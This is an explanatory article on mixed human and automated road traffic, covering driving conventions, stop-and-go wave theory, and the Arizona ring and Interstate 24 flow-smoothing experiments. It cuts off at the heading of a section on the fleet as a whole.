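# What mixed human and automated traffic teaches about AI agents among human conventions

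## What are mixed-autonomy traffic and human conventions?

Mixed-autonomy traffic is road traffic in which software controls some of the vehicles and people drive the rest. It began in a weak form with cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead, and a stronger form now includes taxis with nobody at the wheel. Engineers study it mainly to find out how automation will affect congestion and safety, but the findings are also relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on someone's behalf over many steps, such as booking, trading or writing code. These agents are entering institutions that people built for one another and that run partly on unwritten custom. The road is one such institution, and automated vehicles have been using it for years.

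### Automated vehicles and the machine share

Mixed autonomy can describe any setting in which some participants are automated and the others are people. For roads, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, define it as traffic in which some vehicles are automated and people drive the rest. They deliberately write "automated" rather than "autonomous" because the software in their cars controlled only speed.

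That kind of software is a modified form of adaptive cruise control, a common driver aid. The driver chooses a speed and a gap. The system holds the chosen speed until a slower car comes into range, then switches to a second mode that holds the chosen gap without exceeding that speed. The driver still has to steer and watch the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard for these terms, defines six levels of automation. Adaptive cruise control on its own is Level 1, and a person who stops paying attention while it is on is still the driver. At Levels 3 to 5 the system performs the complete driving task. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems at Levels 4 and 5 do this without needing to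 hand control back to a person. Driverless taxis belong at this end of the scale.

"Automated vehicle" can mean a car that automates only its speed or a car with no driver, which causes confusion because the two kinds have produced different bodies of evidence. The experiments on calming traffic used speed control. In the largest, in November 2022, Lee and colleagues ran 100 ordinary Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using software that overrode the factory cruise control. A person still steered each car, so if a police officer had waved one into another lane, the driver would have seen the wave and turned the wheel. In a driverless car, the software has to recognise the wave and work out what it means. Most of the known failures involving human customs therefore occur with driverless cars.

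The other basic quantity is the machine share, the fraction of participants that are automated, which traffic papers call the penetration rate. SAE International's automation levels apply to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so a car with adaptive cruise control counts as automated only while the driver has it switched on, and the share on a given stretch of road can change from minute to minute. The order of the cars also matters. In a line of ten cars, five of them automated, no automated car follows another if the two kinds alternate, but four do if the automated cars travel together at the back. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) therefore describes a stream by its clustering as well as its machine share, and distinguishes four pairings of leader and follower, each of which can be a person or a machine.

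If automated and human-driven cars are randomly ordered and a share *p* of them are automated, the car directly ahead of an automated car is also automated with probability *p*. Both cars in a neighbouring pair are automated with probability *p*², which is one pair in 400 at a share of 5% and one in four at 50%. So while automated cars are few, nearly every car they meet has a human driver.

### What a convention is

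People on the road avoid one another largely because they share conventions. The standard account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) tries to explain how people can settle on a common practice without agreeing to it. Lewis started from coordination problems, which are situations where people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way.

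The familiar example is which side of the road to drive on. Two drivers, A and B, approach each other on a two-lane road, and each can keep to their own left or right. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses these numbers for two people trying to meet at one of two restaurants. On the road, 1 stands for passing safely and 0 for a collision. The exact values hardly matter, since the argument would still hold if a collision scored minus a thousand.

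Suppose both drivers keep right. If either one alone moves to the left, both drivers' payoffs fall from 1 to 0. Both keeping right is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing alone. It is a strict one, because anyone who changes alone does worse. Both keeping left is also a strict Nash equilibrium, with the same payoffs. A driver in France who believes the left is safer still does better by keeping right, because other drivers do.

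The better side of the road to drive on depends on what a driver expects others to do. A driver who thinks that oncoming traffic will keep right with probability *q* expects an average payoff of *q* from keeping right and 1 − *q* from keeping left, so right is the better choice whenever *q* is above one half. Where everyone already keeps right, *q* is close to 1, and a driver who switches to the left alone does worse. The practice can change only if enough drivers switch together that the rest do better by following them. This threshold is called the tipping point.

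Lewis's full definition is stricter than this sketch. For a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation to be a convention, everyone must conform to it, expect everyone else to conform, and have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also want the last person to conform if all the others do. There must be some incompatible alternative that everyone would want the last person to follow if all the others followed it instead. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

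The condition about the last person goes beyond Nash equilibrium, which concerns only whether I would gain by changing my own action. Drivers who keep right also want the other driver to keep right. The condition about an alternative captures how conventions are arbitrary. Everyone eats and sleeps, but these are not conventions, because no other arrangement would have done as well.

Deciding who goes first is harder than deciding which side to drive on, because the drivers' interests partly conflict. For example, two drivers, A and B, might meet at opposite ends of a gap between parked cars that is wide enough for only one of them.

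| | B gives way | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver would rather go than wait, but would rather wait than have both cars sit there or both enter the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same payoffs for two people whose phone call has dropped, each of whom would prefer that the other pay to call back. There are again two stable outcomes, in which one driver goes and the other waits, and neither driver can tell from the payoffs which one applies.

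Without a shared cue, each driver must in effect gamble, and the equilibrium is for each to go two times in three. Both then enter the gap in four encounters out of nine and both wait in one out of nine, for an average payoff of 2/3. If they have a cue that both can see and that favours each of them half the time, the average rises to 3/2, because one always goes while the other waits. A traffic light is such a cue, and so is the rule "whoever reached the gap first goes first", which needs no equipment. The model is crude because it scores a crash as no worse than a standstill. With a realistic penalty for crashing, the drivers would gamble on going much less often, but a shared cue would still help, provided both drivers read it the same way.

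Philosophers have criticised almost every part of Lewis's definition. The economist Robert Sugden's objection matters here because it concerns customs about who yields. He argued that some stable customs of this kind fail Lewis's test, since a person who benefits from one may prefer that others always give way, even when it is their turn. It seems odd to deny that these customs are conventions. A looser definition includes them by defining a convention as a way of acting that each person follows because the others do, where another way could have worked.

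### Rules, norms and instructions

Drivers also obey things that are not conventions, or not only conventions, and a machine that handles one kind well may handle another badly.

A written rule is one that an authority has set down and can enforce with formal penalties. Rule 109 in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, part of the official British guide for road users, requires drivers to obey traffic lights and cites the statute that makes this the law. Drivers must stop at a red light even when the junction is empty, and they would still have to if half the town ignored red lights. The reason for following a convention, however, disappears once other people stop following it.

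The same practice can be both a convention and a law. Most countries legally require drivers to keep to one side of the road. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), an international treaty, requires in Article 10 that the direction of traffic be the same on all roads in a state, apart from some roads used mainly by through traffic between two other states. It leaves the choice of side to domestic law. As in Lewis's game, drivers need to make the same choice, but it doesn't matter which side they choose.

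In other cases, custom conflicts with the rules. Many British drivers flash their headlights to mean "go ahead", but under rules 110 and 111 of the Highway Code a flash means only that the driver is there, and nobody should take it as an invitation. A convention that two people read differently can be worse than none. Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* describes a near miss in which a driver flashes, a car pulls out of a side road, and another driver, Emily, has to brake hard. The examiners ask whether the flash was inviting the car to pull out or Emily to come through.

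Norms work through disapproval. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules whose sanctions, where there are any, range from gossip to open censure and ostracism. She distinguishes norms from conventions by their relation to self-interest. Drivers keep to the usual side of the road out of self-interest, since they already want to coordinate, but following a norm often means giving something up. For example, a driver who speeds past a long queue for a motorway exit and pushes in at the front saves several minutes by making everyone else wait longer. Most people hold back partly because they expect horns, glares and drivers who will close up to keep them out.

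The line between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because someone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences as well as their own, and others will reproach or distrust them for it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, because people could in principle keep up a convention without anyone feeling that they ought to. A newcomer to the road who breaks a harmless-looking convention may cause resentment as well as confusion.

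Last, a person with authority can give an ad hoc instruction for one occasion. For example, a police officer may wave a line of cars through a red light. Under Article 6 of the *Convention on Road Traffic*, the officer's instructions take precedence over signs, lights, road markings and traffic regulations. The treaty recommends fixed meanings for a few gestures, such as an upright raised arm for "stop". But no map or rulebook can contain the instruction itself, because it doesn't exist until the officer gives it. Software that has learned every traffic law still has to recognise who is waving, whether that person has the authority to direct traffic, and which car the wave is for.

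### What traffic research asks

Research on mixed traffic addresses two questions that call for different methods. One is how a few automated cars affect the whole stream of traffic. Drivers respond to the car in front, so a change in how one car keeps its speed and distance spreads back to drivers who may not know that a machine is involved. Most of this work concerns stop-and-go waves, bands of slow traffic that travel backwards through a line of cars, often with no visible cause. This work needs almost no theory of convention. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, analyse only how cars follow one another and leave out lane changes.

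The other question is what happens when a machine and a person meet and must settle who goes first at a merge, at a crossing or in the gap between parked cars. Each side's best move depends on what it can expect the other to do. A person who misjudges what a driverless car will do can cause a crash or a standstill even if the car obeys every written rule. Knowing how cars follow one another does little to answer this question. The evidence comes from game theory, observation of real encounters and experiments with human subjects.

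Traffic is an informative test case for both questions because it is measured, shared and already mixed. The Nashville experiment took place as a four-mile section of Interstate 24 was coming into service with instruments that record the path of every vehicle on it. Few other human institutions can be observed in such detail. Road users cannot choose whom they meet, and a delay that one of them causes falls on everyone behind, so the effects of a new kind of participant tend to spread to other people. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had reached 14 American cities. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), published in November, gives California regulators' figures of 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides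 in that state in September alone, or about 51,000 a day. There is less evidence about roads on which automated vehicles are common, since hardly any exist yet and researchers have to simulate them. Rahmani and colleagues warn that popular traffic simulators represent the surrounding drivers with simple fixed rules or replay recorded trips, and so miss much of how real people vary and adapt.

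## Why do jams form without a cause, and how can one car dissolve them?

Drivers often get stuck in jams that clear without their passing an accident or roadworks. The usual explanation is a bottleneck, such as a slip road, a tunnel or a dip in the road. In the 1990s physicists argued that jams can also form without one, because a stream of cars above a certain density is unstable and its own small irregularities grow into a jam. The same theory explains how one carefully driven car can calm the traffic behind it. Flow smoothing uses this effect by driving a few vehicles so that stop-and-go waves shrink for everyone behind them.

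### A jam on a ring road

In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) tested the idea on a track with no bottlenecks. They put 22 cars on a flat circular track, 230 metres around, at a motor college in Japan. The cars started almost evenly spaced, cruising at about 30 km/h. The drivers only had to follow the car ahead safely and try to maintain that speed.

Traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then the gaps began to vary slightly, and the variations grew until several cars had to stop for a moment. This formed a jam of about five cars, while the cars outside it drove at about 40 km/h. Whenever the car at the front pulled away, another arrived at the back, so the jam kept its size while moving backwards around the ring at roughly 20 km/h. Jams on real motorways move backwards at about the same speed, as aerial photographs taken in 1967 showed.

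The team's accounts differ on how long the jam took to form. Sugiyama and colleagues show a jam three minutes after the smooth start, while *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) puts the time at about ten minutes.

Many of the same researchers later tested how crowded a road has to be for jams to form. For *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013), Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues laid out a longer, 314-metre ring in a baseball stadium in Nagoya and varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. Traffic stayed smooth with up to 25 cars, and jams appeared from 28 upwards, though smooth flow also occurred with 28 to 30. The threshold was therefore between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, and the original ring, at about 96, was above it. The threshold is about 25 per kilometre on a Japanese expressway, where cars travel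 three times as fast and need three times the space.

Tadaki and colleagues left most of the first day in Nagoya out of these figures because the drivers did not seem to be aiming for the target speed. The drivers were extremely cautious that day, and their speeds did not become more uneven as the track filled up. Excluding those sessions is reasonable for measuring a threshold, but the sessions suggest that whether a crowded road jams also depends on how people drive.

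A jam "without a cause" is therefore one without a local cause. Sugiyama and colleagues accept that jams usually form near bottlenecks, but they attribute this to cars packing together behind the bottleneck until their density passes the threshold.

### Why small disturbances grow

The optimal velocity model, which Bando, Sugiyama and others published in 1995, reproduces this behaviour with a single rule for every driver:

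acceleration = *a* × (V(gap) − speed)

V(gap) is the speed a driver would like to go, given the gap to the car ahead. It is zero when the gap is very short and levels off at the driver's preferred top speed when the road is clear. The number *a* measures how quickly drivers correct their speed. If *a* is 1 per second, a driver who is going 2 m/s too fast slows down at 2 m/s².

Stability depends on the slope of V, called *k*, which is how much faster a driver wants to go for each extra metre of gap. *k* is large in dense moving traffic but close to zero on an empty road, where drivers are already at top speed and another metre makes no difference.

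When the car ahead slows briefly, the gap shrinks and the driver behind slows too, but with a lag. By the time the two speeds match, the gap is too short, so the driver has to go slower than the car ahead ever did to restore it. The next driver back then responds to a larger drop in speed. The problem is worst when drivers react strongly to the gap (a large *k*) but correct their speed slowly (a small *a*). In this model, oscillations grow when *k* exceeds *a*/2.

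That condition comes from the gain, which is the size of a car's speed oscillation divided by that of the car ahead. For small oscillations, a straight line of slope *k* can stand in for V. If the speed of the car ahead then rises and falls with angular frequency ω (2π divided by the period), the follower's speed oscillates at the same frequency, with

gain² = *a*²*k*² ÷ [(*ak* − ω²)² + *a*²ω²]

This is a special case of a formula in *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), by Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues. The gain is above 1 when ω² is less than *a*(2*k* − *a*), which is possible only if *k* is greater than *a*/2. If the gain never exceeds 1, disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car, and engineers call the line of cars "string stable".

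If *a* = 1 per second and *k* = 0.7 per second, the line is unstable because *k* is more than half of *a*. Oscillations with a period shorter than about 10 seconds die out, and slower ones grow. Growth is fastest at ω² = 0.2, a period of about 14 seconds, where the gain is the square root of 0.49/0.45, or about 1.04.

A gain of 1.04 means that each driver exaggerates the previous driver's speed changes by 4%, which nobody in the line would notice. But the gains multiply, reaching about 2.3 over 20 cars (using the unrounded gain of 1.0435) and about 70 over 100 cars. A ripple of 0.1 m/s, too small to feel, would become a swing of 7 m/s, enough to stop slow traffic.

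By the same arithmetic, an oscillation that passes through 20 such drivers is 2.3 times as large when it reaches a controlled car behind them. If that car's gain at that frequency is below 1/2.3, or about 0.43, it cancels all the growth. On a ring, the oscillation then returns to the first driver smaller than it started and shrinks further with each circuit. A controlled car with a gain of 0.8 could offset only about five such drivers, so cars with weaker controllers have to make up a larger share of the traffic.

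The controlled car cannot have a low gain at every frequency. If the traffic ahead permanently speeds up or slows down, the car must eventually match it, or it will fall further and further behind or hit the car in front. It therefore has to ignore speed changes that last seconds and follow those that last minutes.

Real drivers, unlike those in the model, can also see how fast they are closing on the car ahead. Giammarino and colleagues include a response to this speed difference. With a response of strength *c*, waves grow only if *k* exceeds *a*/2 + *c*, so drivers who watch closing speed are steadier. Ring size also matters, because a wave has to join up with itself after a full circuit and the slow waves that grow need room. Giammarino and colleagues derive an exact condition for this, which implies that drivers with *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.7 would settle down on a ring of five cars but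 not on a ring of six at the same spacing. With 22 cars the threshold for *k* is 0.51, close to the 0.5 for an endless road.

This analysis is a linear approximation that holds only while the oscillations are small, so it describes how a jam starts but not the finished jam. Once cars are stopping, their speed cannot fall any further, so the oscillations must stop growing. The approximation also shows only that a controlled car could keep smooth traffic smooth. An experiment was needed to test whether such a car could clear a wave that had already formed.

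### The Arizona experiment

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese experiment with one car whose speed software could control. They had theoretical reasons to expect an effect, because Cui, Seibold and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, had analysed when one automated car can stabilise traffic without any change in how people drive.

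Their ring was 260 metres around, to allow for longer American cars, and held 21 cars in the first two experiments and 22 in the third. The special car belonged to the University of Arizona. A trained driver steered it throughout, so it was closer to a car on cruise control than to a driverless taxi. A camera at the centre of the ring tracked every car, and a device in each one logged its fuel consumption. Each experiment lasted seven to ten minutes and began with people controlling every car. After a wave appeared, the researchers waited at least 45 seconds before intervening.

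The other drivers were university employees with safe-driving training. They knew that one car would switch between manual and automatic control, but not when, and the researchers asked them not to guess. The researchers also told them to drive as if in rush-hour traffic, without overtaking or tailgating, but to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" whenever a gap opened. This was meant to keep the drivers from smoothing the waves themselves, so that any improvement would come from the controlled car. The comparison is therefore with drivers told to close gaps, who may produce stronger waves than ordinary commuters.

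In Experiment A the software was a controller called FollowerStopper. It holds a set speed and slows down only when the gap to the car ahead gets too short. It measures that gap 30 times a second, uses the changes to calculate how fast the car ahead is going, and picks a speed as follows.

| Gap when both cars travel at the same speed | Gap when closing at 3 m/s | Speed that FollowerStopper commands |
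|---|---|---|
| Over 6 m | Over 15 m | The set speed |
| 5.25 to 6 m | 9.75 to 15 m | Between the speed of the car ahead and the set speed |
| 4.5 to 5.25 m | 7.5 to 9.75 m | Between zero and the speed of the car ahead |
| Under 4.5 m | Under 7.5 m | Zero |

The commanded speed changes gradually within the two middle bands, so there is no jolt at a boundary. If the car ahead is going faster than the set speed, the calculation uses the set speed instead of that car's speed. When the car is closing on the one ahead, the boundaries move outwards by the distance it would need to lose the closing speed under steady braking.

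FollowerStopper cannot determine its own set speed. An observer outside the car supplied the speed, and in Experiment A the researchers varied it in steps from 6.5 to 8 m/s.

Experiment B used the same strategy without the software. An observer worked out the average speed over the previous lap, and a trained driver tried to hold it, slowing only to avoid a collision. The driver was told to average 14 miles per hour at first and 16 later.

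Experiment C tested a proportional-integral controller, which needed no outside help. Controllers of this standard type respond both to the current error and to errors accumulated over time. This one worked in four steps:

1. It averaged the car's own speed over the past 38 seconds, about the time needed for one lap.
2. It added a catch-up allowance to get a target speed. The allowance was zero for gaps up to 7 metres and rose to 1 m/s at 30 metres, so that the car did not drop too far back.
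3. It blended the target with the speed of the car ahead. At or below a safety distance of at least 4 metres, only the speed of the car ahead counted. From 2 metres beyond that distance, only the target did.
4. It blended the result with its previous command to avoid sudden changes. At short gaps it skipped this smoothing and reacted at once.

For each experiment, the table below compares the first period that had a wave with the best period under control. Hard braking means braking beyond a threshold that Stern and colleagues derived from the uncontrolled waves. Throughput is the number of cars passing a point in an hour.

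| | A: FollowerStopper at 7.5 m/s | B: trained driver at 16 mph (7.15 m/s) | C: proportional-integral controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed variation (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 to 0.64 (−80.8%) | 2.36 to 1.19 (−49.5%) | 3.85 to 1.74 (−54.7%) |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 to 0.12 (−98.6%) | 9.50 to 2.27 (−76.2%) | 9.66 to 2.47 (−74.4%) |
| Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | 24.1 to 14.5 (−39.8%) | 21.8 to 17.1 (−21.2%) | 26.3 to 20.7 (−21.1%) |
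| Throughput (cars per hour) | 1,827 to 2,085 (+14.1%) | 1,828 to 2,008 (+9.8%) | 1,755 to 1,711 (−2.5%) |

These figures cover all the cars on the ring, so most of the fuel was saved in cars that people were driving normally. The benefit does not depend on automation, since in Experiment B a person who drove in the same way produced much of it. Software adds reliability, because, as Stern and colleagues point out, drivers may not comply with advice to hold a steady speed, as already happens with advisory speed limits on motorway signs.

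The controlled car's set speed made a large difference in Experiment A. At 6.5 m/s the wave weakened but did not disappear. At 7 m/s hard braking almost stopped, and the results were better still at 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s the set speed was higher than the speed of the surrounding traffic, and the wave came back. When the researchers returned to 7.5 m/s, the wave weakened again.

The second spell at 7.5 m/s is a reason to treat Experiment A's best figures with care. Fuel use in that spell was 17.0 litres per 100 km, a saving of 29% rather than 40%, and throughput was up by 6% rather than 14%. The best figures come from a single 55-second period. The experiment's highest throughput, 2,133 cars an hour, came after the researchers had switched the controller off, probably because the wave took time to build up again. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 14% increase was due to the controller.

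In Experiment C, the controller removed the first wave, but a second formed while it was running and also had to die down. Traffic had flowed better before any wave appeared, with fuel use at 18.9 litres and throughput at 2,160 cars an hour, so the controller only partly reversed the waves' effects. A controlled car weakened waves in all three experiments, and the effect went away when control stopped in the two that tested this. That is strong evidence that such a car can weaken a wave, but the evidence that it lets more cars through is much weaker.

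Other accounts of the experiment give different fuel savings. The 2017 preprint by Stern, Cui and colleagues gives 42.5%, 22.1% and 28.1%, which they revised before publication. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review, still uses the older figure, reporting 43% less fuel for what it describes as a single result. The US Department of Transportation's *Track testing suggests stop-and-go freeway traffic can be controlled* (2019) gives a saving of 40% and applies it to motorways, although the experiment took place on a test ring at about 25 km/h. A saving of about a fifth is more typical. Experiments B and C both saved about that much, and *Feedback control algorithms for the dissipation of traffic waves with autonomous vehicles* reports up to 20% from a field test with 22 human drivers.

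### The gap as a buffer

The controlled car matches the average speed of the car ahead without copying its changes of speed. In a stop-and-go wave, the car ahead speeds up after one stoppage, then brakes for the next. A typical driver speeds up with it and has to brake just as hard, while the controlled car holds its speed and lets the gap grow. When the car ahead stops, the controlled car keeps moving into the gap. If it has estimated the average speed correctly, the car ahead starts moving again before the gap closes. Both cars cover the same distance in the same time, but the drivers behind the controlled car are following a car at a steady speed, so they have no changes of speed to amplify.

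If the speed of the car ahead swings by 2 m/s above and below its average every 14 seconds, a car that holds the average speed will see the gap grow and shrink by about 4.5 metres either side of its middle value. The car therefore needs a middle gap of at least 4.5 metres plus a safety margin. Bigger or slower swings require a larger gap. The waves in Arizona were roughly like this. In Experiment A, the cars averaged 6.3 m/s while the wave came towards them at 9.2 m/s, so each car met it about every 17 seconds. With the cars evenly spaced, the average gap was between 7 and 8 metres.

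The buffer also explains why the set speed mattered so much. If the speed is too high, the car uses up its gap, brakes, and starts a new wave. If it is too low, the car opens a gap that never closes and delays everyone behind it. At the right speed, the large gap is temporary. Stern and colleagues found that FollowerStopper no longer left a large gap after the wave had gone.

Stern and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, run by Taniguchi and colleagues in 2015. Five cars drove on a closed course, and the first slowed down as if passing through a jam. The third driver had left a large gap and could keep cruising through the disturbance. This slowdown was staged, unlike the waves in Arizona, which arose by themselves.

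The drivers behind the controlled car do not have to cooperate. As long as they stay behind it, their habit of reacting to the car ahead, which normally makes a wave grow, passes on its steady speed instead.

### What the ring leaves out

The Arizona drivers had to stay behind the controlled car because the track had one lane and their instructions forbade overtaking. On a motorway, another driver can move into the gap that the controlled car keeps as a buffer. Such a cut-in can remove much of the buffer at once, and if the controlled car brakes to restore the gap, the braking disturbs the cars behind. Impatient drivers can also overtake the controlled car and go back to chasing the traffic ahead. Stern and colleagues see the central difficulty with several lanes as absorbing waves without leaving gaps large enough to attract lane changes. Lane changes can also help, because a driver who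 moves out leaves a space that can absorb a wave in the old lane.

A ring also has no entries or exits, so the number of cars and their density are fixed, and nobody has to brake for merging traffic. On a real road, cars joining from a slip road can push the density past the threshold and keep creating disturbances, however well the cars upstream are driven. The ring experiments were designed to exclude these effects, and they provide no estimate of how much motorway congestion comes from car-following alone.

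Driving in a circle gives the controller two further advantages. First, the same wave keeps coming back, so a controlled car that only weakens it at first can try again on the next lap. On an open road, the wave moves upstream and another automated car has to deal with what is left. Second, the car's own speed over the last lap is a good guide to the traffic ahead, because the car has just been driving in that same traffic. On a long road, a controller would need to get that information another way, such as from automated cars further ahead.

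These advantages affect the claim that about 5% of vehicles would be enough, a figure that is simply one car in 21 or 22. Stern and colleagues make the claim on the condition that the automated cars are evenly spaced and can share information, and they expect uneven spacing to require a higher percentage. If 5% of cars were automated and the order were random, the spacing would be uneven, and more than a third of the automated cars would have at least 20 human-driven cars behind them before the next automated one.

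Stern and colleagues presented their work as a first step towards larger trials on motorways. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, later reported steadier speeds behind a single controlled car in one of the four lanes of Interstate 24 near Nashville, where other drivers could overtake it.

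## Does flow smoothing work on an open motorway?

The car that Hayat and colleagues studied was one of 100 that the CIRCLES consortium ran on Interstate 24 from 14 to 18 November 2022. CIRCLES is a group of American universities, including Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers, and several of its researchers had worked on the Arizona ring experiment. They wanted to know whether a few controlled cars could still calm traffic on an open road.

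### A hundred cars in the morning rush

Lee and colleagues hired more than 150 drivers, including security guards, delivery drivers, people from local colleges and relatives of the team. Each driver had a set route and lane, and had to switch on the modified cruise control whenever the car was in that lane. The cars started leaving at 6 a.m. so that all would be on the road by 7:30. They circulated for about two hours on two overlapping loops, because a single loop would have sent so many cars to one exit that the queue might have spilled back onto the motorway. On the instrumented four-mile section, 276 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic.

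Hayat and colleagues expected the 100 cars to make up only 1 to 3% of the traffic. In *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (2023), Nice, Bunting and colleagues put their average share on the last morning at 2.0 to 2.7% across all four lanes, or 2.7 to 3.6% in the three lanes that the fleet used. Someone standing at the roadside would have seen a test car heading for Nashville every 22 seconds. Many of those cars had their controllers off, so they were not smoothing traffic. At most 58 controllers were active at once in the traffic towards the city.

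### A speed planner and a controller in each car

The control system had two layers. A central program, the Speed Planner, calculated a target speed for each part of the road and sent it to the cars over the mobile network. A controller in each car then determined how the car responded to the target.

The Speed Planner needed data on traffic several kilometres ahead. The data company INRIX supplied average speeds for stretches of about half a mile, updated every minute but about three minutes old. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) gives wave speeds of 10 to 20 km/h, so a wave moves 500 to 1,000 metres in three minutes, roughly the length of an INRIX stretch. The planner therefore combined the INRIX speeds with reports that the test cars sent every second. It then averaged speeds over neighbouring parts of the road to get a smooth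 profile, and lowered the target speeds upstream of congestion so that cars would reach it more gradually.

The in-car controller on 97 of the 100 cars was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher score. It had five inputs: the car's speed, the target speed, the cruise control's current speed and gap settings, and whether the car's sensors detected another vehicle within about 80 metres. The team left out the distance to that vehicle because they could not read it on every car model.

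The network output new speed and gap settings for the cruise control, which a small computer entered by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. The factory system still controlled acceleration and braking, with its own safety features. Its longest gap setting was about two seconds, so a larger gap required a lower speed setting. To keep this socially acceptable, the team limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's speed over the past second.

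For training data, the team drove an instrumented car along Interstate 24 and recorded 60 trips towards Nashville, a total of 8.8 hours and 772 km. A simulator replayed a recorded trip as the lead car. The controlled car followed it, and behind came a line of simulated human drivers whose settings made waves grow. At each step the software earned

reward = 1 − *c*₁ × acceleration² − *c*₂ × (speed − target speed)² − *c*₃ × average fuel use − *c*₄ × (1 if the gap is too short or too long, otherwise 0)

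where the *c*s are weights that the designers chose. The fuel term is what makes this a traffic controller and not just an economical cruise control. In a closely related version, which Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the average covers the controlled car and 24 simulated drivers behind it, so the software scores well mainly by saving other people's fuel. The gap term closes a loophole, since a car could also avoid acceleration and fuel use by stopping, or by hanging back absurdly far.

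Lichtlé and colleagues tested their version on six recorded trips kept out of training. With 4% of the cars controlled, average fuel economy improved by 4% on a trip with almost no waves and by 20% on the trip with the most waves. When simulated drivers could change lanes, the improvement ranged from 6% to 15%. These are predictions for a larger share of controlled cars than Nashville had, and the simulated drivers all followed one formula.

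### One car and one wave

Hayat and colleagues used a Toyota RAV4, which accepted direct acceleration commands, and a controller built from explicit formulas. The controller calculated three accelerations and applied the lowest. The first kept the car able to stop however hard the vehicle ahead braked, the second moved it towards a target speed, and the third used a prediction of the vehicle ahead's movement to brake as gently as safety allowed. When the Speed Planner provided no information, the target was the average speed of the vehicle ahead over about one wave period, plus an allowance for catching up, much as in the third Arizona experiment.

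On the morning of 16 November the car met a wave in lane 3, counting from the left. For a while, it and the cars behind it held a steady speed while the cars in front stopped and started. Eventually it caught up with the slowest part of the wave and had to slow down.

The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 m²/s² among cars up to 400 metres behind, a drop of 52%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so in ordinary units of speed the change is smaller, from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s, or about 31%. It also depends heavily on which cars are counted:

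| Cars counted behind the controlled car | Variance compared with cars up to 1,400 m ahead | Variance compared with cars up to the same distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% | −74% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% | −66% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% | −62% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% | −46% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% | −23% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% | −10% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% | +5% |

Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back, and over the full 1,400 metres the benefit was gone. Each row of the table includes the calm cars just behind the controlled one, so for the last row to show no benefit, the cars at the back must have been moving more unevenly than the traffic ahead, or at a different average speed. The table contradicts the 50% reduction over 1,400 metres reported in the paper's introduction. Car-following theory predicts that the benefit will fade, because the human drivers behind amplify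 any remaining oscillation.

It is unclear how much of the 52% the car caused, because the analysis covers one wave on one run, and waves grow, merge and fade on their own. The cars behind met this wave later and at a different point on the road from the cars ahead, so some difference between the two groups would be normal. Hayat and colleagues therefore also looked at lane 1, which had no controlled car and where the wave ran through the whole region. They chose lane 1 over the neighbouring lane 2 because the controlled car might have calmed lane 2 as well. But lanes differ in their drivers and their mix of vehicles, and they compared the lanes by eye. Calculating the same before-and-after variances for lane 1 would have shown how much the wave changed by itself. Some of the other 99 test cars may also have been nearby and affected the result.

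Still, the details fit the theory well. The controlled car held a steady speed while the one in front did not, and traffic became smoother starting at the controlled car, with the strongest effect directly behind it. A wave fading by chance would be unlikely to fade at exactly that point. This is good evidence from I-24 that one car can protect the drivers just behind it from a wave, but we can't tell from a single wave how often this happens or how large the effect usually is.

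### The fleet as a whole

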